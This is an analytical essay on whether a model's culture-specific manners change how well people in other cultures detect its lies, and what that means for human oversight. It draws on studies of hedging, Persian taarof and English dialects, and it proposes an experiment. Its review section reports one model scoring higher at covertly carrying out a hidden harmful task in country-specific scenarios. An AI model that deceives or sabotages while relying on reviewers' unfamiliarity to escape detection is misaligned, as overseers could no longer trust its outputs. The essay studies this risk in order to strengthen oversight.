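Suppose a judge treats every reply that contains a hedge as a lie. The first row below uses the Italian figures, and the others describe invented languages in which polite speakers hedge half the time:

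| Language | Honest replies with a hedge | Lying agent's replies with a hedge | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian game | 16.6% | 29.8% | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Polite hedging, with more when lying | 50% | 67% | 0.44 | −0.22 |
| Polite hedging, with no more when lying | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the second row, hedges are as good a cue as in Italian, but the judge mistakes half of the honest replies for lies. Learning the local norm would correct this, but it wouldn't help in the third row, where hedges are unrelated to lying.

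People seem to adjust to a language's norms for hedging. For *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and the start of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's", then chose whether to rely on that answer or look it up. Japanese speakers relied on hedged answers more in Japanese than in English, while French and German speakers showed no significant difference.

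This adjustment makes some sense. When asked to express its confidence, GPT-4o used a weak expression such as "I think" in 59% of its Japanese answers but only about 4% of its English ones. The study measured reliance on an assistant that might be mistaken, whose hedges could be honest admissions of doubt. Still, the result suggests that a Japanese speaker would be more likely to mistake a lying agent's hedges for politeness, which would shift the judge's response bias towards trust. Sensitivity would also fall if models hedged only slightly more when lying in Japanese than when telling the truth, but nobody seems to have measured this.

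Hedging may have stood out in Italian partly because chatbots normally hedge so little. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces models' overconfidence in English to post-training, where raters were biased against expressions of uncertainty. If companies trained models to admit doubt more often, honest replies would contain more hedges, and hedging could become a weaker sign of lying in every language.

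I have found no comparable evidence about answering with a question.

A question can be a courtesy, a request for necessary information or a way of avoiding a blunt refusal. People who are used to indirect answers may not find them suspicious, as Dando and colleagues suggested about Arabic speakers. Someone who expects direct answers might suspect an honest model of lying when its answer was only polite.

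Having another AI model judge might not avoid this mistake. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) found that models judging human statements often linked justifications and indirect answers to deception. In one collection, a model mentioned justification in its reasoning about eight statements and judged all eight deceptive, although three were true.

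## Whether a model trained on one culture's manners escapes notice elsewhere, and what that means for oversight

The fourth premise of the argument is that a model trained on one community's manners is harder to catch deceiving people in some others. This requires models to have one community's manners and to keep them when they talk to people elsewhere. Tests of politeness and dialect suggest this is only partly true.

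### Persian ritual politeness

The Iranian shopkeeper who says the goods are worth nothing is practising *taarof*, a system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they expect others to refuse and turn down things they want. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 450 role-play scenarios set in Iran. In one, a taxi driver ends a ride by saying "Be my guest this time." Many foreigners would thank the driver and get out, but an Iranian passenger should insist on paying. In about 30% of the scenarios, taarof would be out of place. For example, a CEO shouldn't refuse a traditional tea that an employee has brought for everyone.

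Five models from 2024 and 33 people responded to scenarios in English. The heritage speakers in the table typically learned Persian at home in another country.

| | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as foreigners. Their high scores in the last column are weak evidence that they know taarof, because a model that was always direct would also do well there. Ordinary politeness didn't help much. A politeness-rating program rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite, but only 41.7% met Iranian expectations.

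The same models did much better in Persian. DeepSeek V3's score where taarof was expected rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. They had evidently learned much about taarof but often failed to use it in English, even though the scenarios mentioned Iran. Someone in Tehran who writes to a chatbot in Persian would therefore find it less foreign than the table suggests.

Newer models still have gaps. In *TARAZ*, Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 535 short questions in Persian about Iranian social norms. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 got 42% to 47% right, depending on the scoring method, compared with 72% to 86% on questions about everyday life in Iran, such as food and holidays. Each question about norms had only one accepted answer, so some answers marked wrong may have been reasonable. Two supposedly separate scoring methods also gave results exactly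 five points apart on these questions for nearly every model, which makes the precise figures hard to trust.

A developer can change a model's manners with fairly little training data. Gohari Sadr and colleagues trained Llama 3 on 532 examples of suitable and unsuitable replies, and report improvements of 21.8% and 42.3% from two training methods. Extra training on Persian text alone wasn't enough. Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained that way, scored 40.7% where taarof was expected, slightly below the original model.

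### Default English and its dialects

Chatbots tend to be polite but distant in English. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) had people and three models comment on someone's performance. People hedged less and became warmer when they liked the performance, but the models kept hedging even when they were only giving praise. Readers still preferred the models' comments in 66% of comparisons, so a model's manners can be distinctive without putting people off.

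Models also seem to default to American English. *DiaLLM* (Painter, Srirag and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that models understand messages in Indian, Australian or Northern British English but answer in standard, American-leaning English. The researchers gave three small open models extra text in 18 varieties of English, then trained versions of them to write in Indian, Australian or Northern British English. Two raters per variety compared one model's replies before and after the dialect training. Excluding ties, they judged the later replies more dialectal in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but only 48% for Australian English.

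Adding dialect features didn't guarantee a convincing dialect. Painter and colleagues used a program to count such features and rewarded the models for producing more of them. The training method that raised this count most produced the replies that raters found least dialectal. One model trained on Northern British English wrote about advice that fits "me core values", which combines a dialect pronoun with self-help vocabulary.

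Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) found in *DialectLLM* that models also have trouble understanding dialects. They worked with linguists to rewrite conversations in nine national varieties of English and asked 17 models to identify each variety. Even the best models were right only about 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 recognised Canadian English in 33% of cases and mistook it for American in 31%. In a second task, models had to choose the reply in the right variety from a list, and the best again scored about 70%. The study didn't ask models to write replies, so these results can't show whether they understand dialects better than they write them.

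People may not want a chatbot to talk exactly as they do. The linguists who advised Oh and colleagues thought models should avoid up to 90% of a dialect's listed grammatical features. Native speakers of six varieties preferred replies with only the features the linguists approved in 81% of comparisons, and replies with all the listed features in 4%. So a chatbot that answers a Nigerian in fairly standard English may be using the register Nigerians expect of it, rather than sounding foreign.

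Models' default manners in English are formal, cautious and closer to American usage than to any other. But the defaults change with the language of the conversation, and instructions can override them. In the Finnish Turing test, the model wrote casually enough to pass. The fourth premise therefore applies mainly to models that nobody has told to sound local.

### Three predictions for a judge from another culture

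Suppose that a model with American manners talks to people in a country where those manners are unusual. There are at least three plausible effects on how well they detect its lies:

| Effect of the unfamiliar manners | Lies called lies | Truths called lies | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sounds foreign, and people catch it more easily | More | About the same | Rises |
| People excuse its oddities as foreignness | Fewer | About the same | Falls |
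| People trust everything it says more, or less | More or fewer | Changes in the same direction | Stays the same |

People will catch the model more easily only if they notice that its manners are wrong and those mistakes are good evidence about what they are judging. This is quite likely when they are judging whether a machine wrote the text. Wang and colleagues suggest that native speakers with cultural awareness are better at spotting machine text, but they offer this as background and didn't test it.

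The taarof results give a rough idea of how strong such a cue could be. Suppose an Iranian is unsure whether a chat partner is a fellow Iranian or DeepSeek V3. In English, the model misses taarof in 63% of the scenarios that call for it and native speakers miss it in 18%, so one mistake multiplies the odds that the partner is the model by .63 ÷ .18, or about 3.5. In Persian, the model misses only 31%, so a mistake multiplies the odds by about 1.7. The Persian figure is especially rough because it also uses the 18%, and Gohari Sadr and colleagues report human scores only for English. A human foreigner would make the same mistakes.

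Bad manners are weak evidence of lying. A model that accepts a taxi driver's polite offer of a free ride will probably make similar mistakes whether or not its other statements are true. People would catch more of its lies only if its manners got noticeably worse when it lied, and there is no evidence of that.

The prediction that people will excuse a model's oddities comes from research on foreign accents. *Chinese comprehenders' interpretation of underinformativeness in L1 and L2 accented speech narratives* (Li and Feng, 2023) describes experiments by Fairchild and colleagues in which English speakers read statements that leave something out, such as "Some dogs are mammals." Readers rated these statements more favourably if they believed the speaker had a strong Chinese accent. They tended to think that a foreigner was unable to say more, but that a native speaker was unwilling to, which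 people associate with deception. Li and Feng found similar leniency among Chinese readers. Someone who treated a chatbot this way might attribute an evasive answer to clumsiness.

However, chatbots rarely write like people struggling with a language. In one of Fairchild's experiments, a Chinese speaker with no foreign accent received no leniency, and a model's fluent prose is closer to that case. The leniency also applies to omissions and, according to *Children Treat Grammatical Errors Differently for Native and Non-Native Speakers*, grammatical mistakes, which are different from false claims.

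Listeners don't always make allowances for foreign speakers, even for omissions. In *Social Context Modulates Tolerance for Pragmatic Violations* (Sikos, Kim and Grodner, 2019), American adults marked an eight-year-old boy's biology answers. They rejected true but odd statements such as "Some parrots are birds" more often if the boy was a non-native speaker than if he was an obnoxious native one. They may have meant to help, because the instructions said that his first language had no word for "some" and that he wanted to speak perfect English. Their view of the boy didn't affect how they marked plainly true or false statements, a task closer to checking a chatbot's facts. The Australian students who watched Colombians speaking English became more suspicious of them.

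The remaining possibility is that unfamiliar manners change how trustworthy everything sounds but not how well people tell lies from truths. This would happen if the cues that separate a model's lies from its truths are the same everywhere, or if people can't use them anywhere. In Schlippe and colleagues' experiment, South Africans trusted both true and fake news about their country more than outsiders did, which fits this pattern. But the experiment is a weak test because neither group could tell true news from fake, so it couldn't show whether unfamiliarity reduces that ability.

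I think a shift in trust is the most likely of the three effects when people try to detect lies, mainly because one of the others requires a model's manners to vary with its honesty, and the other requires people to forgive machines as they forgive foreigners. A loss of sensitivity is easier to imagine when people try to detect AI authorship, because experienced readers have far more sensitivity to lose there.

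### The experiment that would decide

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies both a model's cultural training and the judges' culture and measures how well people detect the model's lies. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. In that study, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States talked in their own language to one of four versions of a GPT-4o chatbot. One version had a human name and an informal style, one was warm and asked friendly questions, one did both, and one did neither.

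Participants then played a game in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. Overall, they entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions. Brazilians who met a more humanlike chatbot said they trusted AI more, while Japanese participants who met the informal version without the warmth said they trusted it less. These national differences are tentative because each version had only about 100 users per country, and about five of the 108 comparisons would be significant by chance. Participants also knew they were talking to a chatbot, and it had no instructions to lie, so the study measures trust rather than detection.

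A decisive experiment would use two versions of one model, one trained on the manners of community A and the other on those of community B. Judges from both communities would each assess true and false statements from both versions. The versions would have to make the same claims, about topics the two communities know equally well, in a language all the judges speak well. Indian and British English would be a practical choice. People from each community should first confirm that the version meant to match their manners sounds local, since Painter and colleagues' results show that counting dialect features is a poor substitute for their judgment.

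If d′(A, B) is the sensitivity of judges from A to lies told with B's manners, the loss from unfamiliar manners is:

loss = ½[d′(A, A) + d′(B, B)] − ½[d′(A, B) + d′(B, A)]

This comparison is fair even if one community has better judges or one version is easier to read, because each group of judges and each version appears once on each side of the minus sign. A positive loss would mean that people excuse or overlook a foreign model's lies, and a negative loss would mean that they catch those lies more easily. A loss near zero with a change in c would mean that only trust had shifted. A separate set of judges should guess whether a human or a machine wrote the statements, so that the results for authorship and lying don't get mixed up.

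The experiment would have to be large, because people's average d′ for human lies is 0.24 and even a complete loss of that skill would be a small change. An 80% chance of detecting that change would need about 430 lies and 430 truths in each of the four combinations, or roughly 3,400 judgments. Detecting the loss of half the skill would take about four times as many. Both figures assume that every judgment is independent, but real judges give several each and some statements are much easier to judge than others, so the true requirement is higher.

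### What unfamiliar manners would cost an overseer

According to the fifth premise, oversight that relies on people noticing lies is weaker in communities where the model's manners are unfamiliar. How much this matters depends on how the overseers work. Some checks, such as rating a model's answers during training, reading transcripts or relying on users to report problems, depend on a person's impression of the text. Overseers can avoid relying on impressions by looking up a fact, rerunning the tests that a coding assistant says it passed, or examining the model's internal activity.

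Suppose that a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are deceptive. The first row shows a reviewer who knows the model's manners well, and the others show what might happen to reviewers elsewhere:

| Reviewer | Deceptive outputs flagged | Honest outputs flagged | Lies caught | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar with the model's manners | 60% | 10% | 30 | 95 | 1.53 |
| Excuses some evasive answers | 40% | 10% | 20 | 95 | 1.03 |
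| Finds ordinary politeness evasive | 60% | 30% | 30 | 285 | 0.78 |
| More trusting in general | 40% | 3.7% | 20 | 35 | 1.53 |

The reviewer who excuses evasive answers and the more trusting reviewer both miss 30 lies, but they need different help. The trusting reviewer can tell lies from truths as well as the familiar reviewer can, and would do just as well after learning to flag more answers. If the reviewer who excuses evasive answers flagged more, their false alarms would rise well above 95 before they caught 30 lies.

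The reviewer who finds politeness evasive catches as many lies as the reviewer who is used to it, so counting the lies caught would not reveal a problem. But only about 10% of the first reviewer's flags are correct, compared with 24% of the second's. If someone has to investigate every flag, they will have 315 cases to check instead of 125 and will find no more lies. People may also stop taking flags seriously when they see that most are false.

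Impressions can still help reviewers decide what to verify. Investigating the 125 outputs that the familiar reviewer flagged would uncover 30 lies, compared with about six for 125 outputs chosen at random.

### Who checks models, and in which languages

Companies pay human raters to help train chatbots, but AI systems now do much of the testing. Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses one set of AI agents to invent scenarios and play the user, and another to read the transcripts and score the model's behaviour. *CuBEs* (Ayad, Mitra and Mukherji, 2026) adapted Bloom to test whether people in 12 countries and AI judges agree about what counts as misbehaviour.

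Five paid raters in each country read 31 short conversations or texts in English and said whether the AI showed a particular fault, such as stereotyping or encouraging a delusion. In one, a user in the Philippines asks for help keeping a log about *usog*, a folk belief about the cause of an illness. The AI rejects the belief and names medical causes, but helps with the log. Raters had to decide whether that help amounted to endorsing the belief.

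The study used the conversations to probe 11 questions of this kind. Majorities in all 12 countries agreed on only one, and on four they ranged from a clear yes to a clear no. Raters in Nigeria, Pakistan and the Philippines were strictest about stereotypes. These differences resemble differences in response bias, but the study can't separate bias from skill because there was no independently correct answer. Raters also saw conversations adapted to their own country, so the texts may explain some of the disagreement. With five raters per country, one person could easily change the majority.

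The AI judges differed less from one setting to another than people did. Replacing human raters with a model might therefore remove differences between reviewers in Lagos and London by applying one standard to both. Gemini 3 Flash, which Ayad and colleagues chose for their main experiment, matched the human majority 67.7% of the time. An AI judge can do better when given a written description of the local norm. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the expected behaviour for each taarof scenario, its judgments matched human ones on 94% of a sample of 50 replies.

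Testing in one cultural setting can also miss misbehaviour that happens in others. Ayad and colleagues measured whether models would follow instructions to carry out a hidden harmful task while appearing to do their normal work. On a scale from 1 to 10, Kimi K2 scored 4.7 when the scenario mentioned no country, but averaged 8.3 across the 12 countries tested. The size of the gap is uncertain, because an AI judge did the scoring and each country's score came from only about nine conversations. If the gap is real, reviewers who see only the neutral scenarios will miss the worst behaviour, even if they read the model's manners correctly.

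Governments have begun to test models in more languages. In 2025, an international network of government AI safety institutes published the results of a joint exercise, led by Singapore, that tested whether two open models' safeguards against harmful requests worked in ten languages, including Farsi, Swahili and Telugu. But a model could refuse every dangerous request in Telugu and still mislead Telugu speakers without their noticing.

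### Are impressions too weak for culture to matter?

One objection to the whole argument is that people are already so bad at detecting lies that an unfamiliar culture can hardly make them worse. The hypothetical reviewer with a d′ of 1.53 is far better than the people in most experiments. A reviewer with the usual d′ of 0.24 who wrongly flags 10% of honest outputs would catch only about seven of the 50 lies. With no skill, the same reviewer would catch five. Even if an unfamiliar culture removed all of this reviewer's skill, they would miss only about two more lies per 1,000 outputs.

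I find this objection convincing for untrained people who judge statements by how they sound, like the players of the Italian interrogation game. Their judgments are too weak to rely on for oversight in any country, and they aren't much use for choosing what to verify. Investigating this reviewer's 102 flags would uncover seven lies, compared with about five in a random sample of the same size.

The objection is less convincing for trained reviewers. If people could learn to use the hedges and evasive questions that the classifier in the Italian game relied on, their accuracy could fall much further when those cues stopped working in another language. Some training seems to carry over between countries. Schlippe and colleagues cite an experiment by Roozenbeek and colleagues in which an online game helped people in Germany, Greece, Poland and Sweden recognise misinformation, and country accounted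 for less than 0.1% of the variation in results. But that game didn't involve lies told by an AI system, and all four countries are European.

Trust can also matter when sensitivity is close to zero. Users who believe nearly everything a chatbot tells them will report few problems, and a company that counts complaints could conclude that its model is more honest in their country than elsewhere. An audit that checks a random sample of answers in each country would avoid this mistake, because it doesn't depend on users becoming suspicious.

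Verification is harder in some places than in others, though. A programmer in Nairobi can rerun a test as easily as one in San Francisco, but checking what a chatbot said in Kazakh about a local benefits rule requires someone who reads Kazakh and can find the rule. Classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity might avoid that problem, but they learn from examples, so one trained on English lies would need testing on Kazakh ones before anyone relied on it in Kazakh.
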